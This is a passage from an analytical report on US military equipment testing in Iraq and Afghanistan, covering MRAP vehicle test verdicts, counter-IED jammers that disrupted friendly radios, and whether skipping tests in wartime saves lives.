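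The programme added armour after buying the trucks. *Frag Kit 6 to go on MRAPs* (2007) quotes Brogan from an October 2007 interview: "I'm going to put it on the trucks I've already bought." Some contractors objected that the armour would make the trucks too wide for American highways, and Brogan replied that the trucks were going to a combat zone. *MRAP Armor Update* (2008) puts the extra weight at about 5,000 pounds, or 13 percent for a 19-ton truck. Crews would have to drive the wider, heavier trucks on the same narrow roads.

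The Pentagon also considered a new model, the MRAP II, with stronger built-in protection. This time it bought a few test vehicles from two suppliers before deciding whether to order a fleet. It dropped the 30-ton truck in July 2008, reportedly because of mobility and safety problems, after a year of work and more than $25 million in spending. Buying thousands and finding the same problems in Iraq would have cost far more.

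### The test office's verdicts, 2008 to 2012

In the 2008 entry that remarked on "minimal testing" before fielding, the test office judged all six original models effective but two unsuitable. The RG-33L and RG-31 were unreliable, and the RG-33L was also hard to tow. However, Sullivan reports that Army evaluators rated all six suitable "with limitations", including restricted payloads and fields of view.

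The RG-31's poor reliability mattered because the Pentagon was making it the main MRAP for Afghanistan. It was smaller than the others, and buying from one supplier would simplify repairs. In July 2008 the Pentagon ordered nearly 800 more. The operational tests had finished the month before, but analysis of the results was not due until August. If the Pentagon had waited a few weeks, it would have had the analysis before ordering, though it might still have chosen the RG-31 for its size.

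The office published further assessments in *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Family of Vehicles* (2009), *MRAP Family of Vehicles* (2010) and its entries for 2011 and 2012. The table also includes the office's findings on the M-ATV, the lighter all-terrain MRAP built for Afghanistan.

| Fiscal year | Vehicle | Effective? | Suitable? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Cougar (two sizes), MaxxPro, Caiman | Yes | Yes | Limited off roads and in towns |
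| 2008 | RG-33L | Yes | No | Unreliable, hard to tow |
| 2008 | RG-31 | Yes | No | Unreliable |
| 2009 | MaxxPro and RG-33L ambulances | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| 2010 | Cougar with new suspension | Enough off-road mobility | Yes | None reported |
| 2010 | MaxxPro Dash | No | No | Could not cross rough country, unreliable |
| 2010 | M-ATV | Yes | Yes | Difficult to get out of |
| 2011 | Dash with new suspension | Yes | Yes | None reported |
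| 2011 | Cougar ambulance | Yes | No | Unreliable |
| 2011 | MRAP recovery vehicle | No, off roads | No | Poor mobility and towing, unreliable |
| 2011 | Special forces M-ATV | For transport only | No | Cramped, poor view from the rear |
| 2012 | Dash ambulance | No | No | Too small for patients and medics |

Every assessment of survivability in these annual entries was favourable. The programme had prioritised crew protection and achieved it, but it kept buying vehicles with other faults long after the initial rush.

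The Dash ambulance is the clearest example. The programme bought 250 to meet an urgent need, and soldiers tested the vehicle in November 2011. It was reliable and well protected, but its stretcher berths could not safely hold a patient taller than 5 feet 11 inches. Having a tall soldier lie down in a prototype would have revealed this within minutes. Medics also lacked room to treat the wounded.

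Further testing would have helped less with the recovery vehicle, a truck for towing damaged MRAPs, because developmental tests had already found its mobility and towing problems. The Army and Marines bought 390 of these trucks, which could not manoeuvre in soft sand and struggled to accelerate on hills. The test office said the developer should have fixed the problems found in developmental tests before giving the vehicle to troops for the next test. In 2012 the Army still had not acted on the office's recommendation to improve the vehicle's mobility and reliability.

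### Off the road in Afghanistan

The first MRAPs did best on roads. Their weight made them sink into soft ground, and their solid axles made rough ground harder to cross. A solid axle joins the left and right wheels with a rigid beam, so when one wheel climbs a rock, the other tilts with it and a tyre may lose grip. Independent suspension lets each wheel rise and fall separately, which keeps the tyres in better contact with the ground and the body steadier.

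These limits were already a problem in Iraq and became much more serious in Afghanistan. The smaller MRAPs were meant mainly for urban operations, yet more than 300 soldiers interviewed in the field considered MRAPs poorly suited to patrols in tight city streets. They liked the trucks for convoys and for clearing bombs from roads. Realistic trials in a mock-up of an Iraqi town could have revealed the problem before the big orders, but would have been less useful for predicting how many trucks would later go to Afghanistan.

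In September 2008 the programme bought 822 MaxxPro Dashes, a smaller, lighter version of the MaxxPro meant to be more mobile. Operational tests did not finish until December 2009. They showed that the Dash could not cross rough country and averaged 121 miles between failures serious enough to stop a mission, far short of the required 600. If failures occur at random, a truck with that average has a 44 percent chance of completing a 100-mile mission, compared with 85 percent for one that just meets the requirement.

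A short test on suitable terrain would have revealed the Dash's poor reliability before the purchase. Over 1,000 miles, the Dash would average about eight failures, while a truck that met the requirement would average fewer than two. After engineers fitted independent suspension, the Dash averaged 1,259 miles between failures in June 2011 tests and passed on both mobility and reliability. By then, troops had waited almost three years since the original purchase for a version that passed.

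The Marines moved sooner with their Cougars. In June 2009 their drivers compared the new suspension with the old and found that it gave a considerably better ride on every type of road. By September the programme had bought 1,283 suspension kits for Cougars and for special forces' RG-33s. The Cougars then did well in the December tests, and the drivers' earlier comparison had helped make the early purchase a success. A bare M-ATV cost about $445,000, nearly three times as much as each refit.

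A programme to upgrade the Caiman bought 2,071 new chassis with independent suspension and extra blast protection, but in developmental tests the truck could not stop after prolonged driving in mud. Testing halted until engineers could fix the brakes. The tests caught the fault after the money had already been committed. Many older MRAPs were unsuited to Afghanistan, and Feickert's 2011 briefing mentions reports that some sat unused there because of their size and weight.

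### A lighter truck gains weight

Commanders asked for the all-terrain M-ATV in September 2008, and the first ones reached Afghanistan 15 months later. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) judged the programme a success. The programme still overlapped production with testing, and the Pentagon had ordered 6,244 trucks before operational testing ended in December 2009. But the Pentagon compared prototypes from several companies in blast and driving tests before choosing Oshkosh, whose earlier MRAP had failed in 2007. Before sending any trucks to war, it also confirmed that production models protected their crews and were generally safe to drive.

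The test office's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected All Terrain Vehicle (MRAP-ATV)* (2009) reports that the M-ATV had covered only 2,000 miles of reliability testing before fielding, with another 24,000 planned. In June 2010 the office found that the vehicle moved off roads about as well as an armoured Humvee. Getting out was still difficult because the front seats were high and equipment was in the way. A rollover could also damage the outside door handles, which were the only way to open the doors from outside.

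Special forces bought 421 of their own version, which disappointed them in tests in November 2010. Half of the troops complained of nausea in the back seats, a problem that a few hours of riding in a prototype would have revealed. The truck was also too loud and conspicuous for missions that depended on surprise. The test office's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) All Terrain Vehicle (M-ATV)* (2011) concluded that the seating and reliability problems should have been resolved before that test.

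Another problem was that insurgents in Afghanistan were building larger bombs, as Feickert reported in 2009, and the programme kept strengthening trucks already in the field. The MaxxPro got one underbody upgrade in the war zone, and the Army developed another in fiscal year 2014 to reinforce its floor and side walls, according to Blast Injury Research's *Project Manager Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Supplemental Blast Kit*. The programme had bought 8,011 underbody kits for the M-ATV by September 2011. Early live fire results showed better protection, but the kits added weight. The Pentagon had wanted a truck of 7 to 10 tons, but the design weighed 12.5 tons empty. In March 2011 senior officers raised the limit to 16 tons, within the range of the heavy MRAPs that the M-ATV was supposed to improve on.

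## Why did jammers against roadside bombs cut off friendly radios?

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used jammers to stop some roadside bombs from going off. These transmitters block the radio signals that insurgents used as triggers. The Pentagon spent more than $1 billion on jammers in 2006 alone, according to *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007), a Washington Post report. Some of these jammers also blocked the radios of the troops they were protecting.

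### How a jammer blocks a trigger

A radio-triggered bomb contains a receiver, often from an everyday device such as a cordless phone or a garage door opener. When an insurgent presses a button on the matching transmitter, the receiver picks up the signal and sets off the explosive. A jammer transmits radio noise on the same frequency. If the noise is strong enough compared with the signal, the receiver can't pick out the command.

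*Systems Engineering in Counter Radio-Controlled Improvised Explosive Device Electronic Warfare* (Pesci, 2012) describes two jammer designs. Most early jammers were "active": they transmitted constantly, in all directions, on every frequency a bomber might use. Later "reactive" jammers scan the airwaves and transmit only when they detect a suspicious signal, so they can concentrate their power on a single channel.

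The noise affects any receiver on the same frequencies, and it is strongest close to the jammer, where the crew's own radios are. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a vehicle's radio antenna is 2 metres from its jammer, and a second vehicle 2 kilometres away transmits a voice message at the same power as the jammer. The jammer is 1,000 times closer, so its signal arrives about a million times stronger. Even if only a thousandth of the jammer's power falls within the radio's channel, the noise is still 1,000 times stronger than the voice. Antennas this close together don't follow the square rule exactly, but hills and buildings usually weaken the distant signal even more.

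Radios can weaken jammers too. A reactive jammer must detect a faint trigger signal, and a radio transmitting beside it can drown that signal out. Jammers can also disrupt each other. Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan, who commanded American air forces in the region, described a bomb jammer in Iraq and another electronic system that "got locked on" to each other because nobody had coordinated them. His account comes from a press report that the radio arts organisation Wave Farm reposted.

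### Talking or jamming

In January 2007 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which managed the joint jammer programme, asked companies for a device weighing no more than five pounds that would let jammers and radios work at the same time. Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* quotes the command's warning that jammers could cause the "loss of all communications" from radios on the same vehicle or nearby, and that radios in use could interfere so badly that the jammers "become ineffective". The device had to protect voice radios in three frequency bands, satellite radios, GPS receivers and two systems for tracking friendly vehicles.

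Soldiers worked around the problem by switching the jammer off when they needed to talk. General William Wallace, head of the Army's training command, acknowledged this in Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications*. In Government Executive's *Mixed Signals* (2007), Paige Atkins, who ran the Pentagon's office for managing radio frequencies, says some commanders had to choose between calling for air support by radio, operating radar and using a jammer.

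With the jammer on, a convoy under attack might be unable to call for help or warn the vehicles behind it. If the jammer also blocked Blue Force Tracking, the system that shows where friendly forces are, headquarters could lose track of the convoy. Turning the jammer off left the convoy with no electronic protection against radio-triggered bombs, which in early 2006 made up 70 percent of all IEDs in some parts of Iraq, according to Atkinson.

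Crews weighing these risks could see a jammer's drawbacks more easily than its benefits. A dead radio was obvious at once, but when a jammer blocked a trigger, nothing happened, and the crew might never know there had been a bomb. A crew that switched its jammer off and came home safely could easily conclude that it hadn't needed the jammer. Some troops had also heard rumours that jammers set bombs off.

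A senior officer in Baghdad told Atkinson that investigators had traced some fatal attacks to frequencies that proper jamming could have blocked. This does not show how many crews had deliberately switched their jammers off, because others did not know how to use theirs. Rear Admiral Arch Macy said that troops turned the jammers on "thinking they were protected when they weren't".

By late 2007, radio-triggered bombs had fallen to 10 percent of IEDs in Iraq. Insurgents had turned to other triggers, such as wires and pressure plates, as the Pentagon had hoped jamming would force them to do. That made it less dangerous to drive with the jammer off, but only as long as most crews kept theirs on, because insurgents could have gone back to radio triggers if enough crews had stopped jamming.

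The jammers also disrupted equipment well outside the convoys. Colonel Laurie Moe Buckhout, the Army's electronic warfare chief, says in SIGNAL's *Iraq Hones Army Electronic Warfare* that early jammers disabled GPS and Blue Force Tracking and could affect nearby helicopters and other aircraft. Iraqi ambulance crews could not use their radios, and civilians lost mobile phone service. Drones were also vulnerable because their operators control them by radio. Yochim (2010), in *The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Common Data Links to Electronic Attack*, attributes part of their high accident rate to this dependence on a constant signal.

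### Navy specialists and new equipment

Buckhout told reporters that the Army had no electronic warfare specialists of its own before the Navy stepped in (Kruzel, 2007, *Army Upgrades Its Electronic Warfare Training*). Early in 2006, an Army intelligence officer in Baghdad was tracking trigger frequencies in a large spreadsheet, and a Navy engineer was matching them against 14 types of jammer. Specialists in the United States then worked out new settings and emailed them to units. This took weeks, and by then insurgents were using new frequencies.

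The first 33 Navy specialists reached Baghdad on 15 April 2006, about three years after the first jammers, and hundreds more followed. They adjusted the jammers and antennas and taught soldiers to plan frequencies so that jammers and radios interfered less with each other. In October 2006 the Army started its own courses, which lasted three weeks for battalion staff and six for staff at higher levels. From January 2007 every Army battalion going to combat had to have an electronic warfare operator, according to the Honolulu Advertiser.

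Frequency planning works only if planners know who is transmitting and where. Atkins said the military had no single authoritative record of the frequencies in use and that some of its databases were not updated in real time. The Army was developing software to map frequency use in three dimensions and predict interference between moving units, according to Urgent Communications' *Army’s jamming strategy blows up*.

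Reactive jammers offered a more lasting improvement, because they transmit less often and on fewer frequencies. The Army signed the contract for Duke, its main reactive jammer, in June 2005 and delayed deployment for adjustments and further tests. But when the first Dukes went overseas in February 2006, they worked so poorly in Iraq's crowded airwaves that officials considered scrapping the model. Duke later became a valued jammer, and 13,000 had arrived by mid-2007.

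### Had the Army solved the problem by March 2007?

On 8 March 2007 Wallace told reporters that the Navy's help had "certainly solved the problem", at least "for the present", and that he had heard no complaints about jammers on a recent trip to the Middle East. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a visiting general hears from only some of the troops, and crews may stop complaining once they get used to switching a jammer off.

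Other officials were more cautious. Stu Timerman, who ran the Army's spectrum office, told Urgent Communications only that the situation was "better". Buckhout told SIGNAL that the Army had largely resolved the interference but that some friendly communications systems were still vulnerable.

Interference returned with new jammers. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) describes a vehicle jammer that had at least 20 proposed design changes after the Navy-led programme awarded the contract. One was to stop it interfering with the vehicle's own GPS. Army officials said they could have fielded the jammer sooner with a more direct role on the board that managed the changes. In the meantime, the Army kept using the Duke jammer.

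The best evidence against Wallace's claim comes from Afghanistan. Central Command issued a joint urgent operational need for equipment that would let troops talk by radio while jamming. In response, an Army laboratory designed a filter system with parts for both the jammer and the radio. Boland, in *Breakthrough Continues Comms When Jamming IEDs*, calls it the first technology that kept radio communication going during jamming. Patrols used it to talk to headquarters from up to 80 kilometres away with their jammers running. The laboratory tested it on M-ATVs, which first reached Afghanistan in late 2009, so commanders were still looking for a solution well over two years after Wallace's announcement.

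The laboratory may have used the word "first" partly out of pride in its own work. Frequency planning had probably let many units use some radios and jammers together, but the filter shows that new hardware was still needed. Even after the trial, only 22 filter systems were in use in the war zone.

### What separate tests could miss

In early tests, engineers placed a bomb's transmitter and receiver a fixed distance apart, within sight of each other, and measured how far away the jammer could block the signal. Pesci considers this method valid and conservative, because the layout favoured the bomb. But the measurement did not include friendly radios. More jamming power improved the result, although it also made interference with friendly radios more likely.

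A radio could also pass its own test with no jammer running, as long as crews in two vehicles could talk over the required distance. The jammer and the radio could therefore both meet their specifications and still fail when a crew mounted them on the same Humvee.

Weight caused a similar problem with a portable jammer that the bomb organisation sent to Iraq in 2007. According to GAO, troops made little use of it because it was too heavy to carry on top of their body armour. To find this out, testers had to load a soldier with everything he would take on patrol.

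A short joint test could have found the worst of the radio interference. Testers would have needed to put the jammers and radios in one vehicle and try to reach it from a second vehicle at various distances. The 14 types of jammer in use in early 2006 and the seven kinds of equipment the Navy wanted to protect make 98 combinations. At half an hour each, testing them all would take 49 hours, or about six working days. Setup would add time, and testers would have to repeat some combinations with other settings. But the job would have been smaller in 2003 and 2004, when there were fewer types of jammer.

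Such a test might not have kept jammers out of Iraq. IED attacks rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 in June 2004, and Timerman recalled that "we needed to get something in the field". Commanders might reasonably have sent the jammers anyway, with a list of the radios they blocked and instructions for using both. They would also have known to ask for specialists long before 2006. GAO lists the interference among the military's early training gaps, along with equipment that arrived without instructions.

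The Army also had a site for this work at Yuma Proving Ground. Cast (2007), in *Yuma Proving Ground Working Hard to Help Defeat Threat from Explosive*, reports that Yuma began building a mock Iraqi town for tests of counter-IED equipment in December 2003, and that its staff had tested about 350 systems since 2004. Test reports normally took 60 to 75 days, but the staff produced urgent ones much faster. Wullenjohn (2008), in *Yuma Testing Systems for War on Terror*, reports that by February 2008 Yuma and two test organisations at Fort Huachuca were checking how counter-IED systems worked with other equipment and affected friendly communications. Wullenjohn does not say when these checks began, so some early jammers may have gone through them, but if they did, the results did not prevent the radio problems in Iraq.

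A week of tests on a quiet range would not have revealed every problem. Iraq had 27 million people using unregulated phones and walkie-talkies, and about 150,000 coalition troops with their own transmitters. Baghdad's airwaves varied by neighbourhood and time of day, and the Pentagon spent millions of dollars trying to reproduce them in laboratories and at Yuma. Duke still had trouble in Iraq after months of extra tests and adjustments. Convoys also met other convoys with different jammers, and 14 types allowed 91 possible pairings of different types.

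Computer models can cover many more combinations than a test range. The Naval Research Laboratory built one that calculates how a jammer's signal travels over different terrain and through towns. *CREW Modeling of Effectiveness and Compatibility for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Sjoberg, Szymanski and colleagues, 2008) explains that analysts needed to check jammers against friendly radios, other American and allied jammers, and civilian systems. The Federal Aviation Administration used the model to check whether jammer tests in the United States would interfere with commercial aircraft. The model's predictions of how well jammers blocked triggers agreed well with range measurements, but engineers still had to know which transmitters were nearby.

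Any joint test would also have gone out of date as specialists changed the jammers' settings to keep up with new triggers. Some of the checking therefore had to happen in the war zone. Captain Chris Hess, an Air Force officer who looked after jammers for the Army in Afghanistan, said they were "still in a testing and evaluation process" (Blacke, *552 ACW Airmen support CREW; protect lives*). He and his fellow officers had to correct new faults as they appeared, while patrols relied on the jammers for protection.

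## Does slow testing cost lives?

Patrols in Afghanistan used jammers while officers were still correcting them, because driving without one was more dangerous. The case for cutting tests short in wartime rests on the same reasoning. If a device would save lives, some troops die each month they wait for it, whether or not the tests find a fault. By this reasoning, a test that might find a fault is justified only if finding it would prevent more deaths than the wait causes.

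### When is a test worth the wait?

Suppose a device would protect troops from some of the bombs that are killing them. Counting only deaths, a test before delivery is worth the wait if

p × h × M > D × e × T

The terms are:

- D, the number of troops the bombs kill each month without the device
- e, the share of those deaths that a sound device would prevent
- T, the number of months by which the test delays delivery
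- p, the probability that the device has a serious fault that the test would find and engineers could fix
- h, the number of extra deaths per month that the fault would cause, compared with a sound device
- M, the number of months before someone noticed the fault in the field and fixed it

The left side is the number of lives the test can be expected to save, and the right side is the number lost by waiting.

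Here is an example with invented numbers. Bombs kill 10 soldiers a month, and a test would take three months. There is a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, which would kill four soldiers a month for a year before anyone corrected it. The test can therefore be expected to save 0.2 × 4 × 12 = 9.6 lives. Whether that justifies the wait depends on how good the device is:

| Share of deaths a sound device prevents | Lives lost in a three-month wait | Longest test worth waiting for |
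|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 15 | 1.9 months |
| 32% | 9.6 | 3 months |
| 20% | 6 | 4.8 months |
| 5% | 1.5 | 19 months |

Commanders should send the device at once if it would prevent half the deaths, but wait for the test if it would prevent a fifth of them.

The example overstates the number of deaths caused by waiting because it assumes that every soldier could have had the device on the first day. Factories need time to build up production. If only a tenth of the troops could have received the device during the three months, waiting would lead to 1.5 deaths instead of 15, and the test would be worth doing after all. MRAP deliveries also started slowly in 2007.

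Estimating e is a harder problem. An enthusiast who assumes 80 percent can justify a test of about five weeks, while a sceptic who assumes 5 percent can justify one of a year and a half. Before a device reaches the troops, the best evidence about its benefit usually comes from tests, so people who want to skip them are relying on a number they would need tests to establish. Experts still disagreed about that number for the MRAP ten years after the vehicles went to war.

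### The Marines' request of February 2005

The best-known accusation that a delay killed American troops concerns the MRAP, but testing did not contribute to that delay. On 17 February 2005, the deputy commander of a Marine force in Iraq signed an urgent request for 1,169 MRAP-type vehicles. The fullest account of what happened next is the DoD Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), an audit based on 68 interviews.

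The request went to the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, which works out what equipment Marines need. The Marines' buying organisation had already seen a draft and identified nine possible suppliers. In late March, officers briefed senior generals on a plan to bring in mine-resistant vehicles on a large scale. The Assistant Commandant, the second most senior Marine, favoured buying them and asked for a feasibility review, but the command could not show the auditors that anyone had done one. A working group also wrote a paper on the request. The latest of its three surviving versions recommended buying a limited number of vehicles immediately.

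Then the Marine Corps received $216.8 million for a different vehicle, the M1114, a Humvee built with armour. In June the Commandant ordered enough of them to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq, an estimated 1,809 vehicles at about $415 million. One of his deputies emailed the other generals that the M1114 was the best vehicle available. The general commanding Marine forces in the Pacific replied that the Marines needed more than M1114s.

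The working group last briefed the Marines' requirements council on the MRAP request on 8 August 2005, and said a solution was on the way. The command then stopped work on the request and never gave the council a proposal to approve or reject. The request stayed in a tracking system until November 2006, when an information technology specialist closed the file. The Commandant later told the auditors that he had not meant his Humvee order to rule out MRAPs.

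The auditors do not describe anyone waiting for a test. The working group discussed the reliability of the few MRAP-type vehicles already in Iraq, but it knew about their breakdowns from their use in the war. Eliminating all testing would not have shortened the twenty months between the Marines' request and the joint urgent need that started the MRAP programme in October 2006.

### Gayl's accusation and the Marine Corps' defence

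Franz Gayl, a retired Marine officer working as a civilian science adviser at Marine headquarters, accused the service of "gross mismanagement" in January 2008. He wrote that "hundreds of deaths and injuries could have been prevented" if mass buying of armored vehicles had begun in 2005, according to CBS News' *Did Armored Vehicle Delay Cost U.S. Lives?*. Two senators called for an investigation, and the Marine Corps itself asked for the Inspector General's audit.

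Gayl's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* (2008) blames competition over funding. He argues that officials at the development command saw the MRAP as a threat to lighter vehicles they were already developing. Under the guidance he was given, Gayl did not interview anyone at the organisations he criticised, so his account of their motives relies on documents, emails and other people's recollections. The DoD Inspector General did interview them, and concluded instead that officials took the Humvee decision as the answer to the request and let the rest of the process lapse. Both explanations may be partly right, since cost was one of the issues the working group discussed.

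The Marine Corps replied that the study was only Gayl's personal opinion. General Robert Magnus, the Assistant Commandant in 2008, and other officials said that industry could not have built MRAPs in large numbers in 2005 and that adding armour to Humvees was the best option available. The general who had signed the request told the auditors that the M1114 had met the threat at the time, and that he had expected a new vehicle within two to five years. But his request had described the need as immediate and given it top priority.

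The auditors found no criminal negligence, but they concluded that the development command had failed to follow its own process. They also concluded that in July 2005 it could and should have asked the Marines in Iraq to use the new joint channel. They criticised the whole department too, which had known before 2003 that mines were the main threat to wheeled vehicles in small wars. It had also known that V-shaped hulls could cut injuries by as much as 70 percent and almost eliminate deaths.

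The Marine Corps' argument about the threat is reasonable for early 2005, when most bombs struck vehicles from the side. Insurgents used more bombs that exploded under vehicles in the summer of 2006, in response to the better-armoured Humvees. But trucks ordered in 2005 would have been arriving at about that time, and the general who signed the request said he made it because he expected the enemy to find a way to defeat the M1114 Humvee.

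Factory limits explain why the Marines could not have had thousands of MRAPs in 2005, but not why they ordered so few. In 2004 they got a first batch of mine-resistant engineer vehicles to Iraq six months after the command approved 27. In 2007 the nine companies took nine or ten months from signing contracts to deliver their first 1,169 MRAPs. At that pace, contracts signed in August 2005 would have filled an order that size by about June 2006. The 2007 programme had more money and top priority, so the earlier order might realistically have taken twice as long, until early 2007. Even then, the Marines would have had all 1,169 trucks before the 2007 programme delivered its first hundred or so.

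Gayl's estimate of hundreds of casualties is harder to assess because it combines deaths with injuries and assumes mass production on the scale of 2008, far beyond the 1,169 vehicles the Marines had asked for. The DoD Inspector General did not estimate how many casualties the delay had caused. Any such estimate depends on how much safer troops were in an MRAP than in the M1114s they received instead.

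### How many lives did the MRAP save?

Military officials gave high figures for how well the MRAP protected troops. The DoD Inspector General reported that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an up-armoured Humvee. In *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, Lamb (2017), a researcher at the National Defense University, puts the casualty rate by 2008 at 6 percent for troops in MRAPs and 22 percent for those in up-armoured Humvees. Lamb does not say how the military calculated these rates, but they are presumably shares of the people in vehicles that were attacked. If so, the MRAP reduced casualties in an attack by 73 percent.

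The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) reached a very different result in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* by looking at all deaths in a unit. They used monthly records of casualties, troops and vehicles for 424 Army battalions over 71 months. The Pentagon required them to disguise the vehicle names as Types 1, 2 and 3. The vehicles' prices of about $50,000, $170,000 and $600,000 fit an ordinary Humvee, an up-armoured Humvee and an MRAP, and Lamb identifies the most expensive type as the MRAP.

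In simplified form, their model was

deaths in a battalion in a month = a₁ × Humvees + a₂ × up-armoured Humvees + a₃ × MRAPs + other factors

The difference a₃ − a₂ is the change in a battalion's monthly deaths when it swaps one up-armoured Humvee for an MRAP. The model also included troop numbers, the troops' experience and the battalion's other vehicles. A simple comparison could make MRAPs look worse than they were, because they may have gone to the most dangerous places first. The strictest versions of the model therefore compared each battalion with itself over time and adjusted for how violent its province was that month.

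Over three years, including transport, fuel and repairs, an up-armoured Humvee cost about $345,000 and an MRAP about $780,000. Replacing 100 Humvees with MRAPs therefore cost an extra $1.21 million a month. Rohlfs and Sullivan counted a policy as cost-effective if it saved a life for $7.5 million or less, a figure economists often use. To meet that threshold, the 100 MRAPs had to prevent 0.161 deaths a month, or about one every six months.

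Across seven versions of the model for infantry battalions, replacing 100 up-armoured Humvees with 100 MRAPs prevented a median of 0.002 deaths per month. In four versions, each life saved cost between $15.8 million and $424 million. In the other three, the MRAPs did the same as the Humvees or worse. The earlier switch from ordinary to up-armoured Humvees looked like much better value. In the three versions that compared each infantry battalion with itself, each life saved cost $1.1 million, $1.8 million or $9.1 million, although most of the estimated reductions in deaths were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

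In tank and cavalry battalions, deaths tended to rise with the number of MRAPs. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that these units drove MRAPs in place of better-protected tanks and other tracked vehicles.

An important weakness of the study is that the Army's MRAPs arrived after casualties had already fallen steeply, so there were few deaths left for them to prevent. In the data, battalions had casualties on an average of 0.44 days a month for the up-armoured Humvees, but 0.10 for the MRAPs. When Rohlfs and Sullivan scaled up the MRAP's effect to match a typical month of the war, the cost per life saved in the infantry dropped to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well within their limit. They call this evidence "very suggestive", and the calculation is rough because it multiplies an uncertain estimate by four. Still, it means the study can't show that MRAPs would have been a waste in 2006.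 If the scaled-up figures are roughly right, the vehicles came too late to prevent most of the deaths they could have prevented.

### Gayl's objections and the economists' reply

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, summarised and answered Gayl's published critique of the study. Gayl thought the study had failed to allow for the increase in American troops, new tactics and changes in the enemy's methods. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that their model included troop numbers and adjusted for anything that affected a whole province in a given month. Gayl also pointed out that some Army units had MRAPs before the official counts began. They conceded this, but thought the numbers were too small to matter next to a peak of 8,500. They also accepted that their results covered only the Army, so the answer for the Marines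 could be different.

The main disagreement was over what to count. Gayl wanted researchers to go through the casualty reports attack by attack and compare vehicles. Rohlfs and Sullivan agreed that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP, but objected that attack-by-attack comparisons assume MRAPs don't change how people behave. Insurgents may attack soldiers on foot instead of armoured trucks, and crews who feel safer may take more risks.

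Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attacks on Humvees kill 20 soldiers and the same attacks on MRAPs would kill five. Based on deaths per attack, MRAPs would appear to save 15 lives. But if insurgents shift half their attacks to foot patrols and kill 10 soldiers there, the remaining attacks on MRAPs kill 2.5, for a total of 12.5 deaths and a saving of only 7.5 lives.

Total deaths are the right measure for deciding whether to wait for a test, because they include any deaths that shift from trucks to foot patrols. They also include soldiers who drowned or were crushed when an MRAP rolled over, whom a count of bomb attacks leaves out. But the economists' method could miss some of the MRAP's benefit. If MRAPs discouraged insurgents from planting bombs anywhere in a province, battalions without MRAPs would have benefited too, and the model would have counted this as a general improvement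 in the province rather than an effect of the MRAP. Rohlfs and Sullivan had warned in their first paper that their estimates left out any fall in the number of bomb attacks.

Lamb raises a different objection, that the study measures vehicles by deaths and leaves out the wounded. The Army data recorded nearly nine wounded soldiers for every death, so a vehicle that mainly prevented injuries could be worth buying even if it saved few lives. Lamb adds that replacing a truckload of experienced soldiers costs more than an MRAP. The 2011 paper did estimate injuries, so the criticism isn't quite fair. But its estimates for the switch from up-armoured Humvees to MRAPs ranged from 100 more injuries per life saved to nearly 12,000 fewer. They are too erratic to be useful, so the verdict against the MRAP rests on deaths alone.

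The MRAP clearly protected troops better in a bomb attack, and it probably saved a meaningful number of lives when fighting was heavy, but nobody has a reliable total. In the invented example at the start of this section, a device that prevented 73 percent of deaths would justify only about six weeks of testing. If the device's benefit over the existing vehicle were close to zero, almost any useful test would be worth the wait.

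### What actually causes delay?

The Marines' request stalled because an office stopped working on it, but trouble getting funds was a more common obstacle for urgent equipment. In 2010 GAO published case studies of 23 urgent requests, 11 of them joint, six from the Army and six from the Marine Corps. Funding was the main factor that lengthened the wait in 11 of the 23. One set of communications equipment took 474 days to reach troops in Afghanistan, and officials spent 131 of those days settling which service would pay.

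Rapid acquisition authority could have moved money faster, but the Pentagon had used it only four times since fiscal year 2005. Nobody had the job of deciding when to invoke it, and the services showed little interest in asking for it. GAO also blamed poor training. Army officers often arrived in Iraq without having learned how to write or review a request, at a time when the Army was receiving about 290 requests a month. Unready technology caused other delays. A vehicle-mounted detector for buried bombs took 435 days to begin reaching troops because it was still experimental.

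GAO did not choose the 23 cases at random, so the share delayed by funding may not apply to urgent requests as a whole. GAO's later study of joint needs also found that funding became faster soon afterwards. These programmes had already shortened or postponed many of their tests, so their delays can't show how much longer full testing would have taken.

The test office's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a study of ordinary weapons programmes, sorts the causes of delay into five groups: problems in carrying out tests, faults found in developmental testing, faults found in operational testing, trouble with funding or management, and trouble with manufacturing or software. The office reported that problems in carrying out tests, such as missing instruments, helped delay 26 of the 115 late programmes (23 percent) and were never the only cause. The most common cause was a performance problem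 found in testing. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, an earlier review of 40 delayed programmes found that testing contributed to the delay in seven and was never the main cause.

The test office had an interest in these results. Inside Defense's *Key Issues USAF depot plan LSM design FLRAA program schedule* reports that the 2014 study came out as the office's supporters in Congress were preparing to fight over its independence. The categories also favour testers. When a test shows that a missile misses its target and the programme spends a year fixing it, the office attributes the delay to the missile. A programme manager might reply that the missile would have been delivered on time without the test. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them depends on the comparison in the inequality, which is whether troops would have been better off with the faulty missile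 a year earlier.

Studies of delay also explain only why programmes fell behind schedule, so they do not count a year of testing that was scheduled from the beginning, even if some of it was unnecessary. Disputes with the test office may also slow programmes, but they seem to affect a minority. The services told GAO that they had significant disputes with the office over 42 (9 percent) of the 454 programmes it oversaw in fiscal years 2010 to 2014.

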